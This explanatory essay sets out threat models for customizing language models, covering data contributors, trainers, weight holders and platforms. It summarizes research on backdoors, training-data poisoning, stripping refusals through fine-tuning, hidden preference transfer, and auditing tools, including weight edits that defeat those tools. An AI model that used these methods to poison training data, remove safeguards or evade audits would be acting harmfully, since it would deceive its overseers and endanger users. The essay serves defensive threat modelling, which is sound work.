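# Threat models for model customization: who controls the data, the training, the weights and the platform

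## How a model is customized and who takes part

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Customizing a model means changing those numbers, or adding new ones, after the developer has finished, so that the model does a particular job better. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Companies fine-tune models to sort documents into categories, keep to a fixed output format or answer in a house style. According to Google Cloud, fine-tuning suits customers who have a well-defined task and labelled examples of it.

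A prompt also shapes what a model writes, as do documents that an application fetches while answering, but neither changes the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits its survey of attacks and defences to processes that update a model's parameters, or weights. This limit is sensible because a change to the weights stays in the model whatever the next prompt contains. Such a change can also undo behaviour the developer built in on purpose, such as refusing dangerous requests, and the developer is seldom the only party able to make such a change.

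### One customization, from base model to product

Suppose a travel insurer wants an assistant that answers questions about claims. It picks a base model, which in fine-tuning services means the model a job starts from. Usually the developer has already trained that model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and the insurer relies on this earlier work without checking it. Someone may even have customized the base model already. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide to tuning on its Foundry platform, includes a procedure for further tuning a model that a customer has already tuned.

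The insurer then collects examples. Claims staff write some, a contractor writes others, and the rest come from logs of old conversations. All of these people are data contributors, including the policyholder whose complaint ended up in the logs. The training file can be small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Microsoft has the same minimum, but considers 10 too few to change much and advises hundreds or thousands. In a file of 50, a contributor who wrote five examples supplied a tenth of the training data.

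The trainer is whoever chooses the loss, the settings and the code for a training run. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the examples call for. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss. The settings include the learning rate (the size of each change) and the number of epochs (full passes through the data). In a commercial service, the provider makes most of these choices, and the customer selects from the options it offers.

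The training run can update every weight, or it can leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft uses in its service. For a large weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the customized model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 × 8 and A at 8 × 4,096, the adapter for that matrix holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. An adapter therefore costs little to train and is small enough to share as a separate file. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says full fine-tuning has higher potential quality, while LoRA costs less and needs less data.

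Before deployment, the insurer tests the customized model on examples it held back from training. It may have several versions to choose from, because services save a complete, usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each epoch. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three. The insurer's tests measure how well the model answers questions about claims, but they reveal little about how it behaves on inputs that nobody thought to try.

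Finally, a platform operator hosts the model on its machines, and end users send it questions. The platform operator may be the developer, a cloud company or the insurer itself. Roles can also be split within the customer's organization. On Foundry, ordinary users can train a model, but only someone with an owner's permissions can deploy it. End users cannot alter the weights directly, but they also become data contributors if the insurer later puts their chats into a new training file.

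### What the training examples look like

In supervised fine-tuning, each record pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. The insurer's file might hold the question "My suitcase came two days late, can I claim?" and the answer "Yes. Please send us the airline's delay report and your receipts." The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens (words or word fragments) of that answer, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The biggest corrections therefore come from the parts of the answer the model was least likely to write.

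Each preference tuning example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. For the suitcase question, the preferred answer could be the short one above, and the other could be three equally accurate paragraphs of policy wording. Training raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends a round of supervised tuning on the preferred answers first. A common version, direct preference optimization, uses only the pairs and, according to Microsoft, does not require a separate reward model (a second model trained to predict people's ratings). Anyone who can swap the marks can train the model to favor the worse answers without changing the text.

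In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes candidate answers instead of imitating a fixed one. A grader scores each candidate, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses a puzzle as its sample record. The prompt gives the digits 1 to 9 in order with gaps between them and asks for arithmetic signs that make the total 100. A separate field gives the grader a solution, which is to add 1 through 7 and then add 8 × 9.

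The grader can compare texts, get a score from another model or run Python code that the customer wrote. Microsoft runs this code in an environment with no network access and a two-minute limit. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which the customer also supplies the scoring function, while the service updates an adapter. A customer who writes the grader writes part of the training objective, and so takes on part of the trainer's role without touching the training code.

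### Who controls what

Who carries out each stage depends on how the model is offered. In a closed service, the customer supplies a dataset and the provider keeps the weights. Other hosted services, such as Tinker from Thinking Machines Lab, also let the customer write the training procedure. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and carry out every stage themselves.

| | Closed service | Hosted service with the customer's training procedure | Downloaded open weights |
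|---|---|---|---|
| Assembles the training data | Customer | Customer | Downloader |
| Decides the loss and settings | Provider, apart from menu choices and any grader | Customer, within what the service supports | Downloader |
| Runs the training machines | Provider | Provider | Downloader, or a cloud company it rents from |
| Holds the finished weights | Provider | Provider, and the customer too if the service allows downloads | Downloader |
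| Can refuse to serve the result | Provider | Provider, for copies that stay on its machines | Nobody else, if the downloader serves it |

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* illustrates the closed arrangement. The customer submits a dataset and may set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a multiplier on the learning rate. The customer never holds the model, but receives an endpoint, an address to which the customer's software can send requests. The provider can intervene by screening the dataset, testing the finished model and monitoring the requests.

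Those chances shrink when the customer writes the training procedure. The provider can still read the data, but a model can learn different things from the same file under different loss functions, so a clean dataset is weaker evidence of a clean model. With open weights, the provider's chances disappear, because one person can be the trainer, the weight holder and the platform operator.

Cloud companies also offer tuning for open-weight models. In March 2026, for instance, AWS added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and DeepSeek models to its tuning service (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Any checks a cloud company applies to such a model bind only the customers who tune it there, because anyone can download the same weights and tune them elsewhere.

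### Poisoning, backdoors, refusals and attack success rate

Poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the model learns. The insurer's contractor could do this by writing a few answers that steer policyholders towards a repair firm he owns. If the model then recommends that firm to every policyholder, someone will probably notice.

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present, which makes it harder to spot. The model might recommend the firm only to people who mention a certain airline, and behave normally in every test that leaves the airline out. Early triggers were odd words or symbols. Li and colleagues describe later ones that consist of a long template, a topic or a choice of language, and suggest treating a trigger as a condition on the input rather than a fixed string. Poisoning is one way to install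 a backdoor, but a trainer or a weight holder can install one without tampering with anyone else's data.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests with answers such as "I can't help with that", but further training can erode this behavior. In 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, as Stanford HAI reported. That model is now outdated, but the weakness persists. In their 2026 experiments, Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless examples can still damage the safety training of models that follow instructions. An organization's model can therefore lose its refusals with no attacker involved. Tuning can also have the opposite effect and make a model refuse ordinary requests.

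Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its success rate, the share of test requests on which the attacked model does what the attacker wants. If a tuned model complies with 150 of 200 dangerous requests, the rate is 75%. This figure means little unless it is compared with the untuned model's rate. If the untuned model already complied with 20 of the 200, tuning accounts for only 65 of the 75 percentage points. For a backdoor, researchers compare requests that contain the trigger with requests that don't, because a model that misbehaves on both doesn't have a backdoor.

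Rates also generalize poorly from one model to another. Earlier work reported near-perfect transfer of backdoors between languages in larger models, but Li and colleagues saw no transfer in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### What customers can still buy

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organizations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models with it. The company is now closing the service in steps, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out:

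- On 7 May 2026, organizations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to create jobs.
- On 2 July 2026, so did organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose it too.

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

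Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's closed models through Microsoft. In May 2026 its list of models available for fine-tuning included GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, and it offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three smaller Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Reinforcement tuning from the web console is in preview. The notes up to 23 November contain no announcement of tuning for the Gemini 4 models, which Google released in October and November.

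Amazon's Bedrock platform offers fine-tuning for several of Amazon's own closed Nova models, Meta's open Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), according to the July 2026 list in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

Most of the models that closed services still let customers tune are a generation or more behind the same developers' current models, or are among their smaller ones. Someone writing a threat model for a closed service should check which models it still tunes, and for whom, before applying results from the years when any paying customer could tune OpenAI's models.

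The providers differ in what they say they check. A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes two checks. Microsoft first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if the data exceed a set severity. After training, Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

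OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of content and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any category. OpenAI's *Safety checks* also describes classifiers that sort incoming requests by risk and can cut off a customer who keeps sending dangerous ones. That description applies to GPT-5 and later models, but OpenAI offers supervised tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family.

Google Cloud runs automated classifiers on the use of its models and may log a customer's prompts when the classifiers flag something suspicious. This monitoring covers requests, not training data. The Bedrock list includes models and regions but no mention of checks.

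## Writing down what the attacker controls

A threat model states whom a system has to withstand and what that attacker can do. To write one for a customized model, answer six questions:

1. What can the attacker change?
2. How much of it?
3. When does the change happen, relative to each check?
4. What does the attacker know?
5. What does the attacker want?
6. Whom does the attack harm?

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For customization, it also helps to record how much the attacker controls and who the victim is, because these largely determine which checks can work and who has a reason to run them.

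A threat model should specify which parts of a record the attacker controls. The contractor who writes some of the travel insurer's training examples writes both the question and the answer. A policyholder whose complaint ends up in the file controls only the question, because claims staff write the answer. NIST lists this kind of restriction separately, under the name "label limit". The threat model should also state how many records the attacker controls, both as a count and as a share of the file.

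NIST points out that a backdoor attacker must control some of the model's inputs as well as some of its training data, because someone has to supply the trigger when the model is used. The contractor could send the trigger himself, or he could pick one that ordinary policyholders will type anyway, such as an airline's name. An airline's name would affect far more people than a code word only he knows, so the threat model should specify who supplies the trigger.

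The timing of the attacker's access is easy to leave out. Suppose the insurer screens its training file on Monday, trains on Wednesday and audits the finished model on Friday. Someone who can edit the file on Tuesday avoids the screening but still faces the audit, while someone who can replace the model on Saturday avoids both. Li and colleagues describe published models whose backdoors appear only after the downloader fine-tunes or compresses them, so the insurer should audit the version it will deploy.

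Some defences depend on the order of events. *ReplayAudit* (2026) is a scheme for checking that an outside company trained a model as agreed. The company must seal its records of the run before it can know which steps the auditor will repeat. The threat model also lists what it excludes, including collusion between the company and the auditor, and harmful examples in the agreed training data. Customers can therefore see that the audit checks how the company carried out the training, and that they need to check the data separately.

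Li and colleagues distinguish what the attacker knows about the task and its data, the victim's training settings, and the defences in place. The contractor knows the task well but may know nothing about the settings. Whether he knows the defences is harder to establish, so the cautious assumption is that he does.

NIST groups attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making it produce wrong output and extracting private information. The insurer's assistant could stop answering valid questions, steer people to the contractor's repair firm, or reveal another policyholder's details. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev lists misuse as a further goal, in which someone who wants the model to work well deliberately gets around the restrictions its owner has placed on its use. If the attacker needs the behaviour to survive later fine-tuning, retraining may be a defence.

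### Positions as sets of permitted changes

Cryptographers define an attacker by listing the operations the attacker may perform, then ask whether any combination of them lets the attacker succeed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) applies this approach to language models by specifying each attack's permitted capabilities, phase and goal. The same approach works for customization, using four symbols. D is the training dataset, T is the training procedure (including the base model it starts from), θ is the finished weights, and f is the function users reach when they send a request. If everyone is honest, training produces θ = T(D), and the platform serves the function that θ computes.

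| Position | What the attacker may choose | Whose copy changes | Usual victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | At most k records in D | The model trained by the dataset's owner | The owner and its users |
| Fine-tuning customer | All of D | The customer's own tuned model | People the customer targets with it |
| Trainer | T: the loss, settings and code | The model from that run | Whoever ordered the training, and its users |
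| Weight holder | θ | A private copy | People the holder targets with it |
| Weight publisher | θ | Copies that other people download | Downloaders and their users |
| Platform operator | f | Whatever the platform serves | The platform's customers and users |

For a single copy of a model, these sets nest. A customer can submit any dataset that a contributor could have produced. A trainer who controls the code can make it load a different dataset, and so can produce any model the customer could. This isn't true of someone who can choose only the loss and must train on data that another party has locked. A person who can edit weights directly can write any weights that a training run could produce. A platform operator can serve any weights, or a different model to each customer.

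If an attack works with five examples, anyone with more control over the same copy can carry it out too. A defence that stops an attacker who can set the weights freely also stops the contractor with his five examples, but testing a defence against the contractor gives no evidence that it would stop a malicious trainer. These inferences assume that the attackers have the same knowledge and goal, and act at the same time relative to the checks.

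This order no longer holds once there is more than one copy of the model. Someone who downloads an open model can change every weight in it without affecting the insurer's assistant, which runs on another copy. The contractor can change only five records, but those records go into the model that policyholders use. Neither is the stronger attacker in general, so a description of an attacker's position needs to record both the permitted change and the copy it affects.

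A changed copy of a model reaches other people through publishing, which gives the attacker only limited control. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who can alter a model file, for example as a malicious maintainer or through a compromised publishing account. The altered file still has to enter a distribution channel, and any harmful action the model requests still depends on what the receiving system authorizes. *SilentCall* (2026) studies hidden behaviour in models that operate software tools. It assumes that the publisher fully controls the data, the training and any reward, but has no control over the user's prompts, the machines the model runs on or the user's monitoring. The downloader can therefore still use defences that don't involve the weights, such as restricting what the model may do.

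### Why data and weights each need two positions

A contributor and a customer could submit the same example. The contributor's victim is the insurer, which has good reason to screen the file and test the result. A customer who tunes a model to help with fraud gets the model he wanted and won't report a problem, so only the provider has a reason to check. A customer can also use a tuned model against his own users, and then the provider may be the only party that can protect them.

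Attackers who control the weights divide in the same way, into those who hold them privately and those who publish them. A private holder who removes a model's refusals may use it against people who have never touched it. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that this holder has no incentive to install a security patch, and that patching by honest users does not protect the public from the holder's unpatched copy. A publisher's victims chose to download the model. In *SilentCall*, they pick it for its benchmark scores and may watch the commands it issues, but do not inspect the weights or test the model adversarially. They could do more to protect themselves if they knew the risk, but advice to downloaders does not stop a private holder.

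Broader categories hide these differences. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a single adversary who may supply fine-tuning data, adapters or model updates, and lists restricted fine-tuning services and signed updates among the defences. Restricting a service doesn't block an adapter that someone trained at home and posted online, and a customer can still submit a harmful dataset when updates are signed. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks by whether they run from data to model, model to data and so on, which puts poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) in one class. This grouping suits their study of how attacks on data and models feed into each other, but it is too coarse for choosing a defence, because the three attacks call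 for different checks by different people.

### Two taxonomies from 2026

Li and colleagues describe four kinds of attacker, distinguished by what they can access: training data, parameters, a channel for distributing adapters, or a fine-tuning service. Zingg and colleagues, who study models with public weights, data and training code, also describe four, but distinguish them by their relation to the organization that develops the model. Their inference-time adversary influences a model only through its inputs. Their external poisoner posts harmful content where developers may collect it, or passes off altered weights as the originals. The other two are a malicious insider and a development organization that is itself malicious.

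| Position | Li and colleagues | Zingg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Training data manipulation | External poisoner or insider |
| Fine-tuning customer | Black-box fine-tuning interface | No direct match |
| Trainer | No separate type | Insider or malicious developer |
| Weight holder | White-box parameter access | Discussed under the inference-time adversary |
| Weight publisher | Adapter distribution; white-box parameter access for whole models | External poisoner or malicious developer |
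| Platform operator | No separate type | Malicious developer, if it serves the model itself |

An attacker who holds the weights does not fit well in the scheme of Zingg and colleagues. They group fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals with jailbreaks, which they assign to the inference-time adversary. But they define that adversary as someone who can only send inputs, and someone who fine-tunes the weights changes the model. The distinction matters because a provider can filter a user's requests, but nobody can enforce a filter on a private copy.

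A list of permitted changes doesn't fully describe their insider. An employee who slips poisoned examples into a dataset may change no more records than an outside contributor. But he works inside the organization, perhaps after the outside data have passed screening, and he has to evade code review, data audits and access restrictions. The threat model should record his position as contributor and, under timing, which checks have already been run when he acts.

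The list from Li and colleagues is closer to what a fine-tuning provider needs, because it separates someone who can only upload data from someone who can edit parameters. It has no entry for someone who chooses the loss or the code but doesn't otherwise change the weights. Hosted services that let customers write the training procedure put them in this position.

### A worked case: introspection adapters

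In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted fine-tuned models to describe in plain language what they had learned from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned several hundred versions of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a behaviour they had chosen. One version introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks.

They then trained one more LoRA adapter to work with all of these versions. Call the base model M, the changes in version i Δᵢ, and the shared adapter A. At each step they held M and Δᵢ fixed, attached A and asked a general question x, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. The target answer y was a first-person description of the behaviour in that version. Training changed only A, to reduce

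L(A) = −log p(y | x), with p computed by M + Δᵢ + A,

averaged over versions and questions. The questions were much the same for every version, so A could not do well by giving one fixed answer. Its output had to depend on Δᵢ.

The researchers added a second stage to reduce invented reports. They ran the adapter on versions they had kept out of the first stage, and another model scored each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then used preference tuning to favour reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least two points lower.

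The main test used *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattery or a covert preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. *AuditBench* installs each behaviour by two methods and combines each method with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gives four training configurations. An AI agent questions each model using one auditing tool and submits ten guesses. The run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

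This scoring does not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses, which is lenient on a tool that invents behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues report that their tool often does this, tending to report the behaviours it was trained to report even on models that have none of them. In a test for deliberate underperformance, it wrongly reported some form of underperformance at a rate of 15.8% on *AuditBench* models. A provider that blocked every model with an alarming self-report would block honest customers too.

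The results also depend on how the behaviour got into the model. In *AuditBench*, the agent's success rate, averaged over tools, was 51.3% on the easiest training configuration and 22.2% on the hardest. The configurations differ in both data and loss, so which attackers a success rate applies to depends partly on who can choose the data and the loss.

In a test closer to a real fine-tuning service, Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that behaved normally in plain text but complied with dangerous requests written in a cipher. The training data were either harmless or encrypted, so a provider that screened them might find nothing. For each model, the researchers collected 100 self-reports and had another model reduce them to the five likeliest behaviours. One of the five was correct in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%), and the method caught seven of the nine models at least once. The reports described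 the loss of refusals but never mentioned the cipher. I think this test is the more useful one for a provider, because it covers a case where screening the data is a weak defence.

*Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls the weights could cut the adapter's detection rate from 100% to between 0 and 20% on seven models.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different attackers. Shenoy's team considered a customer who supplies only data to a provider that runs the training. Merrill and Medley considered a firm that downloads a finished model from a publisher it has no reason to trust. In the notation above, the customer chooses D and the publisher chooses θ. Shenoy and colleagues describe the cipher test as simulating an attack on a fine-tuning service, but they do not state what the attacker cannot do, so a reader could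 easily have taken 57.8% as a guide to downloaded models.

The two situations differ in who could change the weights between the adapter's training and the audit. The adapter learned to report on models that start from a known base and change through ordinary fine-tuning. A provider knows whether a customer's model meets that condition because it ran the job on its own machines, but a downloader has to rely on the publisher's account. Checking the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, would show that the file arrived as published, but not how the publisher made it.

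Other audits rely on similar trust. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) compares a model with its base to test whether refusals have been removed, and concludes that such an audit is only as strong as the evidence that the base is genuine. It proposes using a hash signed by the base model's publisher, or hardware-backed proof of the model's lineage, instead of relying on the uploader to name the base.

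In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) later improved the training of introspection adapters. They found that the adapter soon memorized the models in its training set, so they made more models by averaging the weights of pairs of existing ones. On *AuditBench* behaviours in a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of correct self-reports by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. Boëlle and colleagues suggest using such an adapter to certify open models. The potential attacker would then be the publisher, who controls the weights, but the paper's main experiments don't include an attacker who alters weights to defeat the adapter.

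The provider in this case also has to trust its own handling of the model after the audit. If an employee can replace the file before deployment, the deployed model may not be the one that was audited. A defensible claim for the adapter would be that it identified the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of runs on nine models. The claim would be limited to a provider that trained each model itself and controls the weights until it serves them, and to customers who chose all the data but did not design their attack around the adapter.

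## Attackers who contribute part of the training data

The travel insurer already takes examples from a contractor and from policyholders, and it might add answers generated by another model. The developer of its base model relied far more on strangers, because developers pretrain language models (train them from scratch to predict text) largely on web pages.

### Which routes are practical

The web is the best documented of these routes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to place chosen material in public datasets. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses from which users later download the images. When a domain name on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. At the time, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, for $60.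 Datasets built from Wikipedia use snapshots taken on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a moderator soon reverts it. The researchers estimated that this could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring edit limits and bans. They did not poison any datasets, and they found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack on the two datasets they checked.

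*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted in a website's comment section, where almost anyone can post, would end up in a training set. The researchers detected comments on 3.4% of sampled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into stored copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters of a public data pipeline. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Automated posting makes that feasible, but the researchers did not test live websites, some of which would block the posts.

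The problem is different for contractors, because writing training examples is their job. Nobody has established how easily an attacker could get hired or how often a hired contractor turns hostile. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) say the practical feasibility of poisoning through contractors is less well studied than that of poisoning through the web.

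The evidence on user feedback is older. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the preference data used to train a reward model, trying to install a trigger that would make the final model comply with any harmful request. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. One of a few paid raters could supply that share, but one user of a popular product would struggle to. I would be cautious about treating 5% as a safe limit, because Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's, did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The real threshold could be a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage.

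Researchers have also passed unwanted traits from one model to another through training data, but only in experiments. A company that buys synthetic examples, or generates them with a model it has not checked, is exposed to this risk.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Research on pretraining used to assume that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Large models look safer under that assumption, because developers train them on more text and an attacker must plant more documents to reach the same percentage. Souly and colleagues instead tested attacks with a fixed number of poisoned documents.

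They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random points in training, and repeated every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

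Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity (how hard a text is to predict) of the model's output with and without the trigger. They considered an increase of 50 enough to show noticeable damage. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

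The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, even though the larger one trained on more than 20 times as much clean text for each poisoned document.

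The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They also used OpenAI's service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest file and 0.09% of the largest.

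The learning rate had a much larger effect than the size of the file. In files of 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1. The insurer's choice of learning rate therefore affects how many examples its contractor needs.

Later studies of fine-tuning also found thresholds in the number of poisoned examples, though these differ widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and one with 7 billion needed 15. *SilentCall* tested hidden tool commands across 161 training runs, and no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even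 when those made up 49% of the data.

The figure of 250 documents was measured for a simple behaviour, and Souly's team say that more complex ones may need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as agents that issue commands on a user's computer. They designed the poison to make the agent issue one harmful command whenever a rare string appeared in its input. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of test prompts. With 200 times as much poison, or 0.1% of the training text, the figure averaged 10.5% over three runs. It reached 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that users would type themselves. The corpus stayed the same size throughout,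 so these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus.

Nobody has published a test like Souly's on a model larger than 13 billion parameters. Current commercial models are far larger, and no one knows whether 250 documents would be enough to poison one.

### Preferences hidden in ordinary answers

Anyone who read Souly's poisoned documents would notice the gibberish, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, works through training data with no such obvious sign. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They filter out any reference to cats and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of these lists.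 The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

Number lists would be an unreliable means of attack because the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the adapter's rank (the width of its two thin matrices). In one setting, the untuned model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they updated all the weights, and largely disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing. "Artifact" may be too strong a word, because Clarke and colleagues transferred a trait in a Gemma model while updating all its weights, although the trait vanished later in most of those runs.

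*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) made the attack more practical. The researchers told a teacher model to think well of one of four targets (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The researchers deleted every answer that matched a list of telltale words or that another model rated as even slightly favourable to the target. The remaining answers looked like training data for concise writing. For instance, the teacher wrote "A software intermediary" when asked to explain what an API is.

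Number lists mostly fail to pass on a teacher's preference when the student comes from a different model family, but these answers did pass it on. After training on pro-Catholic data from a Gemma teacher, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of answers to the relevant questions, even though the researchers discarded a random tenth of the data. The rate was near zero for models trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction.

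The success of this attack depended on the share of training examples that were poisoned rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, since both were 40% poisoned.

Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned data, so they are a better guide to buying a whole synthetic dataset from a dishonest supplier than to hiring one dishonest contractor among many. A version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000, but the researchers did not separately vary the number and the share of poisoned examples in that version.

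### How count and share can both matter

I think the main difference between implanting a general preference and implanting a rare trigger is whether the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. A general preference affects the model's answers to all sorts of prompts, and training on clean answers to similar prompts moves the model back towards neutral. A rare trigger appears only in poisoned examples, so the clean examples don't show the model what should follow it.

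A toy calculation makes this concrete. Let 1 stand for an answer that carries the preference and 0 for a neutral one, and let s be the share of training answers that carry it. A model that must give one prediction x for all these prompts minimizes its average squared error,

s(1 − x)² + (1 − s)x²,

by setting x = s. A file with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 and one with 4,000 out of 10,000 both give x = 0.4. Now suppose the model can distinguish prompts that contain a trigger. Every training example with the trigger is poisoned, so s = 1 for those prompts however much clean text surrounds them. The model only has to see the trigger often enough to learn what follows it, and that depends on a count.

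This explanation simplifies real training, and neither team tested it directly. It does fit the results in both papers and an earlier finding that Clarke and colleagues cite. In that finding, taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the transfer in ordinary subliminal learning.

Adding clean data can help a poisoning attack work. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the same teacher without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined data answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never to prompts that mentioned other names. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone did not produce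 the effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so the student cannot tell which one goes with German. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the learned trait is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

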